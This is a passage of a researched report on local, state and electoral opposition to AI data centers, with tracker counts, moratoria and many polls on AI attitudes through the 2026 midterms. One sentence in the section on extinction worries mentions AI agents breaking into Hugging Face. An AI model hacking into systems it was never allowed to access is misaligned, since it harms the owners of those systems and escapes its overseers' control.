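5. Environmental agencies issue permits for generators and for the use or discharge of water.
6. Either side can sue over the decisions. In August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning for a $24.7 billion project in Prince William County, Virginia, because the county had not properly announced the hearing, and the developers appealed.

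Residents gain most by getting projects moved from by-right approval to a public vote by local officials. Bridges found that many counties, including Loudoun and Fairfax in Virginia, have made this change and now require noise studies and hearings. Revenue still gives officials a strong reason to vote yes. Virginia's auditors estimated that a typical data center permanently employs only about 50 people, but in one county data centers supplied 31 percent of local government revenue.

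Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials in June 2023 over a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled the project a month later, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*.

A developer that fails to win a rezoning can also return with a plan that doesn't need one. DC Blox proposed a 50-megawatt data center in Henrico County, Virginia. In July 2024 the planning commission postponed a decision over concerns about noise and appearance, and the company withdrew in November. Three months later it announced a building one-third the size and farther from homes, a partial win for residents. The new building would be on a part of the same site that needed no rezoning, though the county still had to approve the site plan.

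### A rejected rezoning in Michigan

In 2025 the developer Related Digital asked Saline Township, a farming community of about 2,000 people near Ann Arbor, to rezone 575 acres of farmland for a data center. Residents objected to the loss of farmland and the project's demand for power and water, and in September the township board rejected the request by four votes to one.

The developer and the landowners sued within days. They argued that the township had violated a Michigan law that forbids local governments to exclude a lawful land use entirely if there is a demonstrated need for it. A long case could have cost the township more than it could afford. In October, the township settled, allowing the data center in return for limits on noise and water use and about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and community projects.

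OpenAI and Oracle then announced that they would use the site. In December 2025 state regulators approved the utility's contracts to supply the site with 1,400 megawatts, without holding the full hearing that opponents and the state attorney general wanted. Construction of the $16 billion project went ahead, which Fortune (2026) describes as "community opposition steamrolled by corporate momentum".

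The township's refusal did win money and conditions that a by-right approval would not have. Other places have bargained from the start. St. Louis, Missouri, secured about $15 million in community benefits in exchange for supporting a data center, according to Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans*.

### How many projects opposition has stopped

Most published totals come from two commercial trackers. Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, a consulting firm that helps clients assess political risks to data centers. The tracker counts a project as blocked if authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition, and as delayed if opposition disrupts the schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. Heatmap Pro, the research service of the energy news site Heatmap, counts only cancellations that follow local opposition.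 It surveys officials and reviews regulatory filings and local media (Heatmap News, *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026).

| Compiler | Period | Blocked or delayed | Canceled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | About two years to March 2025 | $64 billion, of which $18 billion blocked | |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | 48 projects, $156 billion | |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | At least 75 projects, about $130 billion | |
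| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | 45 projects, $68 billion | |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | | At least 25 projects |
| Heatmap News | January to September 2026 | | At least $260 billion |

The figure of 48 projects for 2025 comes from Miquel Vila, the analyst who maintains Data Center Watch. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives both $152 billion and $156 billion for the year. Its *Q1 2026* reports that the early 2026 total was the highest it had recorded for any quarter. The number then fell in the spring, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

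Heatmap Pro also recorded a rise in cancellations, from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025. The 25 projects would have required at least 4.7 gigawatts of power, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. At least 20 more cancellations followed in the first quarter of 2026, a quarterly record. About half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were eventually canceled.

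A single Arizona development accounted for $14 billion of the $18 billion in Data Center Watch's first count of blocked projects. The developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 but by August had announced a similar project nearby with the mayor's support. The "delayed" figure includes a 300-megawatt project in Powhatan County, Virginia, that officials had approved in October 2024. Data Center Watch cautions that regulation, the availability of utilities, economic incentives and market conditions contribute to delays, so opposition may not be the sole cause of any particular delay.

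Heatmap Pro counted about $130 billion in data center cancellations from July to September 2026, and it thinks this total is too low because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports $64 billion in halted investment for the same quarter, and *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) cites a count of 16 stopped projects by another tracker, Relae. The trackers agree that cancellations were rising, but the dollar estimates differ by a factor of two.

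### Local moratoria

Under a data center moratorium, a local government usually stops accepting applications for a fixed period while it writes rules. Some councils adopt one before any developer has shown interest. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists an 18-month pause in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one in Independence County, Arkansas, that runs through 2031 because of limited local water.

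The number of local measures against data centers grew quickly in the summer of 2026. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by early August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Using legal documents and local reports, the news site The Information counted 300 local bans in late June and more than 500 in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans surge past 500 nationwide*. Heatmap's count of more than 530, cited in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*, includes any local law that bans or restricts data centers. The National League of Cities found only 76 local governments that had adopted or attempted a moratorium or ban, but it did not claim that its list was complete.

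In these counts, a 45-day pause and a permanent ban each count as one measure. In Maryland, Harford County has banned data centers outright, Baltimore has paused only those of at least 10 megawatts, and Frederick County exempts existing projects, according to WMAR's *Bans, pauses and new rules*. Pima County, Arizona, adopted a 120-day pause in September 2026 that did not cover the two projects residents had complained about. TechRadar's *US counties are desperately trying to stop data centers from taking over* reports that the Goldwater Institute, a conservative legal group, still demanded that the county rescind the pause.

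The research firm SemiAnalysis compared more than 400 local restrictions with records of thousands of projects and concluded that local moratoria and New York's state pause were likely to delay only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts. By comparison, it expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, most moratoria leave existing approvals alone, and many expire before a project needs its next permit. Michigan's 45 moratoria affected almost no planned capacity. One moratorium that did work, in a Pennsylvania township, took effect before the developer had filed for its permit.

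This finding can be consistent with Heatmap Pro's $260 billion because the two measure different things. SemiAnalysis asked whether moratoria would delay projects on its construction forecast, many of them already under way. Heatmap Pro counted proposals that developers abandoned after any kind of local opposition, which is most likely to happen early. Hearings and withdrawals have therefore probably stopped more projects than moratoria have. A moratorium may also deter proposals that never appear in either count.

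Industry groups oppose the pauses, arguing that the country needs data centers. Doug Kelly, head of the advocacy coalition American Edge Project, told La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* that they are the country's "next foundational block of infrastructure", comparing them to railroads and highways. This national argument gives a particular county little reason to accept a data center that could be built elsewhere.

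### Pauses in Maine, New York and Texas

Developers cannot avoid a statewide pause by moving to another county. Maine's legislature passed the first such pause in April 2026, covering data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have stopped a project in the town of Jay that had strong local support. She said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay, and she signed a separate law excluding data centers from state tax incentives, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*.

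New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on large data centers in June. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, imposed the first statewide pause by executive order. The order stops certain state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more while regulators write standards. SemiAnalysis estimated that it delayed about 0.8 gigawatts of data center capacity.

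Texas followed in early August, when Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered a pause while the state's grid operator audited the data centers that had asked to connect. He told the state environmental agency not to issue permits for data center projects. The law firm Bracewell interpreted this as covering even projects that would generate their own power without connecting to the grid, and expected the pause to last until the audit ended in mid-December. *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in* (Stan, 2026) presents the two states as part of the same pushback, but Abbott's stated concern was the grid, while Hochul's order deals with environmental standards. Both governors acted without legislation, so each can lift their pause without the legislature.

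### Ireland and Chile

In Ireland, the grid operator, EirGrid, limited new data centers with little pressure from neighbors. It feared blackouts and had in effect stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin several years before 2024, when data centers used 22 percent of the country's metered electricity. In December 2025, the energy regulator allowed developers to connect new data centers again if they provide enough generation or storage of their own to match their demand.

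Chile's best-known dispute was over water. In 2020, during a long drought, Google won environmental approval for a data center in Cerrillos, on the edge of Santiago, that could draw up to 169 liters of groundwater a second. A residents' group called Mosacat campaigned against it. In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the approval because the assessment had not properly considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. That September, Google said it would restart the application with an air-cooled design.

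In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao mistakenly wrote that the Cerrillos data center would use more than 1,000 times as much water as the local population. After Masley questioned the comparison, Hao found that a unit error in the official figures had inflated it about a thousandfold, and she corrected it. The permitted maximum was equivalent to about 166 liters a day for each of the area's roughly 88,000 residents, close to what a person uses at home. The data center could therefore have used about as much water as all the households in Cerrillos, though Google might never have used its full allowance.

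## What opinion surveys show

Public hearings attract people who already have strong views about a data center, while national surveys also reach people who would never attend a hearing. Some surveys measure attitudes, meaning whether people like AI or worry about it. Others measure salience, meaning how important people think AI is compared with other issues, or support for a policy such as stricter rules. Americans' attitudes have become more negative since 2021, and large majorities want slower development and more regulation. Yet hardly anyone mentions AI when the polling firm Gallup asks what the country's most important problem is.

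### Attitudes since 2021

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization, has asked US adults the same question every year since 2021. Respondents say whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. The latest survey, in June 2026, had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The percentages below come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

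| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The total has barely moved since, even though lawsuits, strikes and data center disputes have multiplied. While the total stayed flat, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

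Pew's question can also miss concern that has grown stronger, because someone who was mildly worried in 2023 and is furious in 2026 gives the same answer both times. Other pollsters did find a recent increase in negative views. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* reports that the share of YouGov respondents with negative views of AI rose from 34 percent to just over 50 percent in the three years to May 2026. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 55 percent of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in less than a year (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*).

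NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters how they felt about AI between 27 February and 3 March 2026. Fortune reports that 26 percent were positive and 46 percent negative, and that only the Democratic Party and Iran scored worse among the subjects tested. Women under 50 and voters under 35 were especially negative, while men over 50 were very slightly positive on balance, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026).

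More Americans expect AI to have a negative effect on society than expect it to have one on them personally. In February 2026, Pew surveyed 5,119 adults about the next 20 years. Forty percent expected AI to affect society negatively, and 31 percent expected it to affect them that way (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The gap is wider for jobs. In Pew's June survey, 71 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64 percent in 2024, while 27 percent of workers told Gallup they worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

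Public opinion of AI has not improved as chatbot use has grown. About half of adults used a chatbot in early 2026, up from a third in summer 2024. Adults under 30 use chatbots the most and are also the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

### Experts and the public

In 2024 Pew asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. It found the experts mainly through the programs of AI conferences.

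| Percentage who | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Were more excited than concerned | 11 | 47 |
| Were more concerned than excited | 51 | 15 |
| Expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17 | 56 |
| Expected AI to lead to fewer jobs | 64 | 39 |
| Worried more that regulation would be too weak than too strict | 58 | 56 |

Experts may be more enthusiastic than the public partly because they know more about AI and partly because many of them earn their living from it. Pew had no complete list of experts to sample at random, so the figures describe the experts who replied and may not hold for the whole profession. The agreement between experts and the public on regulation is harder to explain by knowledge or financial interest. It weakens the idea that people want stricter rules only because they don't understand the technology.

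### How much AI matters to people

Each month Gallup asks adults by telephone, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" It offers no list of answers, and people can name more than one problem. Gallup puts mentions of AI in a category called "advancement of computers/technology".

Gallup (2026) found that fewer than 0.5 percent of 1,200 adults gave an answer in that category in July 2026, and that the share had not exceeded 1 percent in any month that year. The share was 1 percent in each of the next two monthly readings on Gallup's *Most Important Problem* page. In July, 28 percent named the government or poor leadership, 12 percent immigration and 11 percent the cost of living.

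The category could understate concern about AI, because a person who fears being replaced by a chatbot might answer "jobs". But unemployment and the environment each drew only 1 percent in July, and no one mentioned energy. Even if all those answers were about AI, the total would be only 2 or 3 percent.

Far more people cite AI as a concern when a pollster names it. Chapman University's 2026 survey of American fears asked about AI for the first time, and 51.9 percent of more than 1,200 respondents were afraid of it harming the political process. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* ranks this fear third, though the differences between third and tenth place are within the margin of error. The NBC exit poll in which 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" also named the subject.

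Few people mention AI in response to Gallup's open question, which measures what they already have on their minds, but many express concern when Chapman's survey asks about it directly. A candidate or local campaign can exploit that difference by bringing the subject up.

### Support for slowing and regulating AI

Majorities have told several pollsters that AI is moving too fast:

- **January 2026:** 60 percent of registered voters, in Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?*
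- **February 2026:** 63 percent of adults, in Pew's survey. Only 2 percent thought it was moving too slowly.
- **May 2026:** over 70 percent of adults, in an Economist/YouGov poll.
- **October 2026:** 64 percent of adults, in an AP-NORC poll described by Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September 2026, finds that most respondents want AI development to slow down and very few want it to stop completely. Most also think the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both wishes would be difficult to satisfy unless China slowed down too, and respondents did not have to choose between them.

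Support for regulation goes back to the start of the backlash. In 2023 Pew asked people who had heard of chatbots such as ChatGPT whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating them or not far enough, and 67 percent chose "not far enough". The 58 percent in Pew's 2024 survey is not directly comparable, because that survey covered AI in general, included all adults and let them answer "not sure", which about a fifth did. In both the spring and summer of 2026, 68 percent told the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

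Many people who want AI regulation doubt the government can do it well. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans, reversing the earlier pattern. About six in ten adults also lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, so distrust of the government doesn't amount to support for self-regulation.

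### The United States and other countries

Americans are among the most worried about AI in the countries Pew has surveyed. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of US adults were more concerned than excited in 2025, and that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries. The median across all 25 was 34 percent. Italy matched the United States at 50 percent, and Australia, Brazil and Greece came close. In South Korea, only 16 percent were mainly concerned, so concern does not simply rise with a country's wealth or its exposure to technology.

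In the same survey, Americans were also less likely to trust their own country to regulate AI effectively, at 44 percent compared with a median of 55 percent across the countries surveyed.

Stanford University's annual AI Index, which uses surveys by the polling company Ipsos, shows a similar contrast. In 2024, 83 percent of respondents in China expected more good than harm from products that use AI, compared with 39 percent in the United States and 36 percent in the Netherlands. The worldwide share rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025. Ipsos recruits its respondents online, and in countries such as China and India they tend to be more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. The gap between the United States and Asia is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

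### How wording changes the results

Removing the neutral option from a poll can make AI look more or less popular. Gizmodo's *People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE, Poll Finds* reports that 27 percent of voters in NBC's poll were neutral. Seven weeks later, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether their opinion of AI was favorable or unfavorable. Almost none gave a neutral answer, with 43 percent favorable and 54 percent unfavorable. In both polls, more voters viewed AI unfavorably than favorably, but the favorable share was 17 points higher in the Fox poll.

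Poll results on which party would handle AI better also depend on the answer options. Voters in Fox's poll preferred Democrats to Republicans by 51 to 46 percent. In NBC's poll, which also offered "neither" and "about the same", 19 percent chose Democrats and 20 percent chose Republicans.

The differences are largest for data centers. Gallup first asked about them in March 2026, modeling the question on its long-standing one about nuclear power plants. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71 percent of respondents opposed a data center "in your area to support artificial intelligence", 48 percent strongly and the rest somewhat.

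The table below compares Gallup's result with those of six other surveys, two of them by Annenberg. The August figure comes from academic survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo, and the October figure comes from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Pollster | Date in 2026 | Sample | Opposed to a local data center |
|---|---|---|---|
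| Gallup | 2–18 March | 1,000 adults | 71% |
| Quinnipiac University | Mid-March | 1,397 adults | 65% |
| Annenberg | Survey ending in March | US adult citizens | 49% |
| Milltown Partners | 10–20 May | 6,872 registered voters | 34% (38% in favor) |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% |
| Academic researchers | August | 1,000 adults | 65% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | 72% |

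A Politico poll also found a much narrower margin than Gallup, with 46 percent opposed and 35 percent in favor.

Gallup and Annenberg were both interviewing people in March, so news events can't explain the 22-point gap between them. Some of the spread among the surveys comes from whether they offered a middle option. Only about 2 percent of Gallup's respondents gave no opinion, while 28 percent of Milltown's took neither side. But among people who took a side, opposition was still 72 percent in Gallup's survey, 57 percent in Politico's and 47 percent in Milltown's. The share of respondents strongly opposed in Gallup's survey exceeds the share opposed at all in Milltown's.

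Milltown Partners is a public affairs firm that advises leading AI laboratories and technology start-ups. It recruited voters from online panels and oversampled Texas, Georgia, Michigan, California and North Carolina, where developers have current projects. Its result is the only one in the table with more people in favor than opposed, which suits its clients. However, Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* reports that 49 percent in the same survey favored a moratorium on new data centers and only 16 percent opposed one, a result the industry probably did not want. The firm's ties to the industry are a reason to look for other polls that agree with it before relying on its 34 percent figure.

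Groups that want to restrict AI commission polls too. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, published a survey of 2,000 adults in which 64 percent said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. Few people would say they wanted unsafe AI, so the result is little evidence of what they would give up to prevent it.

### What opposition to data centers expresses

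People who follow the backlash disagree about whether data centers are really its largest target. According to Axios, many Americans are directing at data centers their anger about an AI future they don't want but fear they'll have to pay for. On this view, they oppose the buildings because they have no vote on the chatbots. Masley, the blogger who disputes claims about AI's water use, thinks people oppose data centers mostly because of the harm they believe the buildings do to the environment and the economy.

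One piece of evidence that opposition to data centers reflects general anger at AI is that it depends little on how close people live to one. Only 8 percent of opponents in Milltown's survey knew of a data center near their home, and in April 2026 Pew found that living near an existing or planned one made little difference to people's views. In the ABC poll, 66 percent opposed new data centers anywhere in the country, nearly as many as the 72 percent who opposed one in their own community. If noise and traffic were the main objections, far more people would presumably accept a data center in someone else's county.

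But people can have practical objections to a data center they don't live near. It can still raise their electricity bills, and someone who has read about water shortages elsewhere may reasonably fear one at home. People can also object to a proposed data center without already living next to one. The 8 percent figure shows that few opponents have direct experience of the problem, but it doesn't show why they object.

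People's own explanations support Masley's view. In the August survey, 28 percent gave environmental reasons, 15 percent mentioned quality of life, 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or its industry, and 10 percent mentioned utility costs. Gallup found a similar ranking when it asked members of its online panel an open question in April. Half of opponents mentioned the use of resources, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. About a fifth mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs. Most of the remaining concerns were about AI itself.

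These answers may overstate how practical the objections are. People often can't identify the causes of their own opinions, and someone who already dislikes AI may repeat the water argument because it is the one they have heard. Gallup found that 78 percent of people who worry about the environment opposed a local data center, but so did 52 percent of those who don't. More people opposed a local data center than a local nuclear power plant, which 53 percent opposed. But a nuclear plant supplies electricity, so this comparison does not prove hostility to AI either.

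The evidence from changes over time is also mixed. Annenberg recorded a 12-point rise in local opposition between its spring and summer surveys, while the share who thought the government had done too little about AI stayed at 68 percent. That suggests people were changing their minds about the buildings in particular. But the results by age suggest that opposition is linked to concern about AI more generally. Gallup found no meaningful age difference in March, whereas in October the ABC poll found opposition at 80 percent among adults under 30 and 69 percent among those 65 or older. Young adults are also the group whose concern about AI has grown most in Pew's surveys.

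An experiment could separate the explanations better than another opinion poll. Pollsters could describe the same data center, with the same demand for power and water, to randomly assigned groups, telling one group that it would serve AI, another video streaming and a third hospital records. If opposition were much higher in the AI group, distrust of the technology would be the likely cause. Pollsters could also tell some people that the developer would pay for all new power lines and use no water for cooling. Much lower opposition among those people would support Masley's explanation. Interviewing the same people before and after a developer proposed a project nearby could also help show whether their opinion of AI or of data centers changed first.

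On present evidence, Masley's explanation fits what most opponents say, but it doesn't account for all of their opposition. This matters because a developer can address worries about water and bills with a better cooling system and a separate electricity rate, but can offer much less to someone who objects to what the computers are for.

### Where extinction ranks among people's worries

In their October 2026 poll, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked people to rate possible consequences of the growth of AI.

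| Possible consequence | Rated "high risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacking into secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Extinction came last, but a third of adults is a large share for an unprecedented event. About as many, 34 percent, saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier. The top worry is also hard to classify as either a present or a future danger, since AI agents had broken into Hugging Face only three months earlier. In experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, participants also worried more about present harms than about extinction.

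Polls that use milder wording find much more concern about losing control of AI. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 52 percent of 1,004 registered voters polled in early March 2026 were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61 percent of adults agreed that AI could threaten the future of humanity. The lower figure in 2026 does not show that fear has declined, because each pollster described a different danger and offered different answers. Even in the Fox poll, more voters (80 percent) were extremely or very concerned that AI was eroding trust in the news and social media. In the September CBS poll, most adults worried that AI would harm people by acting on its own, but more worried that people would use it to harm others.

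Party differences also depend on the question. In the Fox poll, 58 percent of Republicans were worried about AI taking control, which put them among the most worried voters. ABC found that 40 percent of Democrats but only 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The wording may explain the reversal, but the timing may also matter. By October, President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", and Republicans may have followed his lead.

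A "high risk" rating mixes how likely people think an event is with how bad it would be. Someone can consider extinction much less likely than hacking and still want the government to work on preventing extinction first. The ABC ranking is therefore better evidence of what people expect from AI than of which AI problems they want lawmakers to put first.

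## How opposition reached elections and legislatures

By the end of 2026, many politicians were acting on AI because they had come to expect voters to punish them if they didn't, even though few Americans name AI when pollsters ask about the country's biggest problem.

### How an issue reaches the agenda

The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold explained in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) why legislators sometimes take up a problem that few voters are thinking about. A cautious legislator considers both what voters want now and what they would want if an opponent raised the subject. Arnold called the latter "potential preferences". A challenger can turn them into votes against an incumbent if voters notice a harmful effect, can trace it to a government action, and can connect the incumbent to that action.

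Voters can link the costs of data centers to specific decisions by politicians unusually easily. Residents see what they pay for electricity every month, a tax break may have helped attract the data center, and a particular politician signed or voted for that tax break. A novelist whose book was used to train an AI model has also suffered a loss, but it didn't result from a vote in Congress.

Officials had an early warning in November 2025, when Democrats won two seats on the Georgia commission that regulates electricity prices after a campaign about rising bills. By August 2026, politicians in both parties were changing position. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, boasted in 2025 about Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion on AI infrastructure in the state. In 2026, facing a Republican opponent who promised to halt data centers, he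 signed an order imposing strict new requirements on their developers. In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor ran ads attacking his Democratic opponent for suggesting that the state could become a global center for AI data.

AI was not yet a partisan issue, so politicians could not rely on party loyalty for protection. Clara Ence Morse, a Washington Post reporter, told PBS in August 2026 that candidates' general politics did not predict their positions on AI the way they would on abortion or immigration. The Post had found that candidates in at least 45 states mentioned AI on their campaign websites. Data centers were by far the most common subject of the AI policies they discussed.

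In a memo on the Ohio race quoted by Truthout (2026), the committee that helps elect Republican senators called data centers an anchor around the neck of the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted. It predicted that if he lost and data centers were blamed, politicians elsewhere would "not go near the next one". That could happen even if data centers didn't cause the defeat, as long as other politicians believed they did.

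### The fight over state AI laws

AI companies had long complained that they might have to follow fifty different sets of state rules. They wanted preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI regulation into a large budget bill, which passed the House 215 to 214. The bill contained no federal rules to replace the state ones.

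The Senate can pass a budget bill by simple majority, but only if its provisions concern federal money. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban on state AI regulation as a condition for receiving a share of $500 million in new broadband grants. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had objected to the House version, and 17 Republican governors asked the Senate to drop the ban.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had reason to worry about the ban because her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year ban that spared laws on child safety and artists' likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child-safety groups objected that the condition could cancel the exemption, and Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. Early on 1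 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the ban, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina casting the only vote against.

The tally overstates how strongly senators opposed the ban. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once the deal had collapsed, and so did others who had been willing to accept it. But the complaints that broke the deal came from parents and musicians, who had grievances about AI already in use.

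Republican leaders tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defense bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025, President Trump instead signed an executive order. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down or Congress overrode them.

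The order also called for a draft federal law. The draft was to leave in place state rules on child safety and most state rules on data centers, which shows how much local opposition the White House already expected. In June 2026 members of the House released another bill that would override state AI laws, but it had not become law by the election.

### Rival super PACs

The companies also prepared to punish politicians who opposed them. Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, followed the example of the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC had spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, when he lost his Senate seat in 2024. Other candidates could see that opposing the cryptocurrency industry would draw heavy spending against them.

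The main groups announced the following sums by February 2026. They are opening budgets, so final spending may have been much higher.

| Group | Position | Main funders | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One light national standard in place of state laws | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | $125 million raised in 2025 |
| Meta's super PACs | Election of state politicians friendly to AI | Meta | $65 million |
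| Public First Action, a nonprofit with an allied super PAC for each party | Stronger AI safeguards; opposed to preemption without them | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic |

AI companies were therefore funding both sides, though the side that wanted fewer rules had far more money. That side had an early success in June 2026, when Alex Bores lost a Democratic primary for Congress in New York. Bores had written the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time). Some ads from Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by the AI industry, ignored that law and attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that serves the immigration authorities. The group evidently did not think that defending AI would win votes.

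*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that super PACs favoring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories in November. Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina received $4.5 million in AI money and lost to Annie Andrews, whose ads called Graham "Data Center Darline", according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

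Some accounts of the industry's defeat include money spent for other purposes. Truthout mentions $224 million that Elon Musk spent on the Texas elections, and $55 million that a cryptocurrency super PAC spent against Brown, who was running for the Senate again. Musk had many reasons to support Republicans, and cryptocurrency firms were pursuing their own policies. Republicans also lost heavily across the country, so donors who had mostly backed them would have seen many of their candidates lose whatever voters thought of AI.

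### The 2025 vote in campaign advertising

Between 2020 and 2024, Democrats and their allies ran just two ads that mentioned large technology companies, according to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026). In the 2026 campaign, it found such messages in paid advertising for 136 federal and governors' races, costing about $60 million. *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story published by KSL, puts spending on television ads that mentioned data centers at $380 million. Tech Oversight looked for criticism of technology companies by Democratic campaigns, while the $380 million can include ads from either party and ads that mention data centers only in passing.

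Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wants Democrats to run against the technology industry, treats the number of campaigns using this message as evidence that it works, since campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them. The number is reasonable evidence of what campaigns believed in the summer. But campaigns also imitate each other, and by the start of November operatives in both parties were telling the New York Post that attacks on data centers were performing badly.

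The House's 2025 vote on state AI laws gave challengers something more specific to use. Curi (2026), in *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*, describes Democratic ads that attacked Republican incumbents for that vote in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania districts that Democrats then won. The vote supplied the personal connection that Arnold thought a challenger needs. The connection was somewhat unfair, because House members voted on the whole budget bill and never separately on its ban on state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative, admitted in June 2025 that she had not known the ban was in the bill when she voted for it.

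### Results in Texas, Ohio and Georgia

Democrats won 54 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats on 3 November 2026. The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* calls the result the party's biggest congressional landslide in half a century. The party also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, three states with many data centers under construction or planned.

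| Race | Result | Role of data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Texas governor | Gina Hinojosa defeated Greg Abbott | She promised to keep a moratorium until the legislature passed rules on water, power, air and property rights |
| Texas senator | James Talarico defeated Ken Paxton | Paxton had turned against data centers late in the campaign |
| Ohio governor | Amy Acton won | She had endorsed a moratorium |
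| Ohio senator | Sherrod Brown defeated Jon Husted, 50 to 45.1 percent | Brown's ads called Husted "the face of data centers" |
| Georgia governor | Keisha Lance Bottoms won | She had endorsed a moratorium |
| Georgia senator | Jon Ossoff won reelection | He attacked "the titans of Silicon Valley" in his victory speech |

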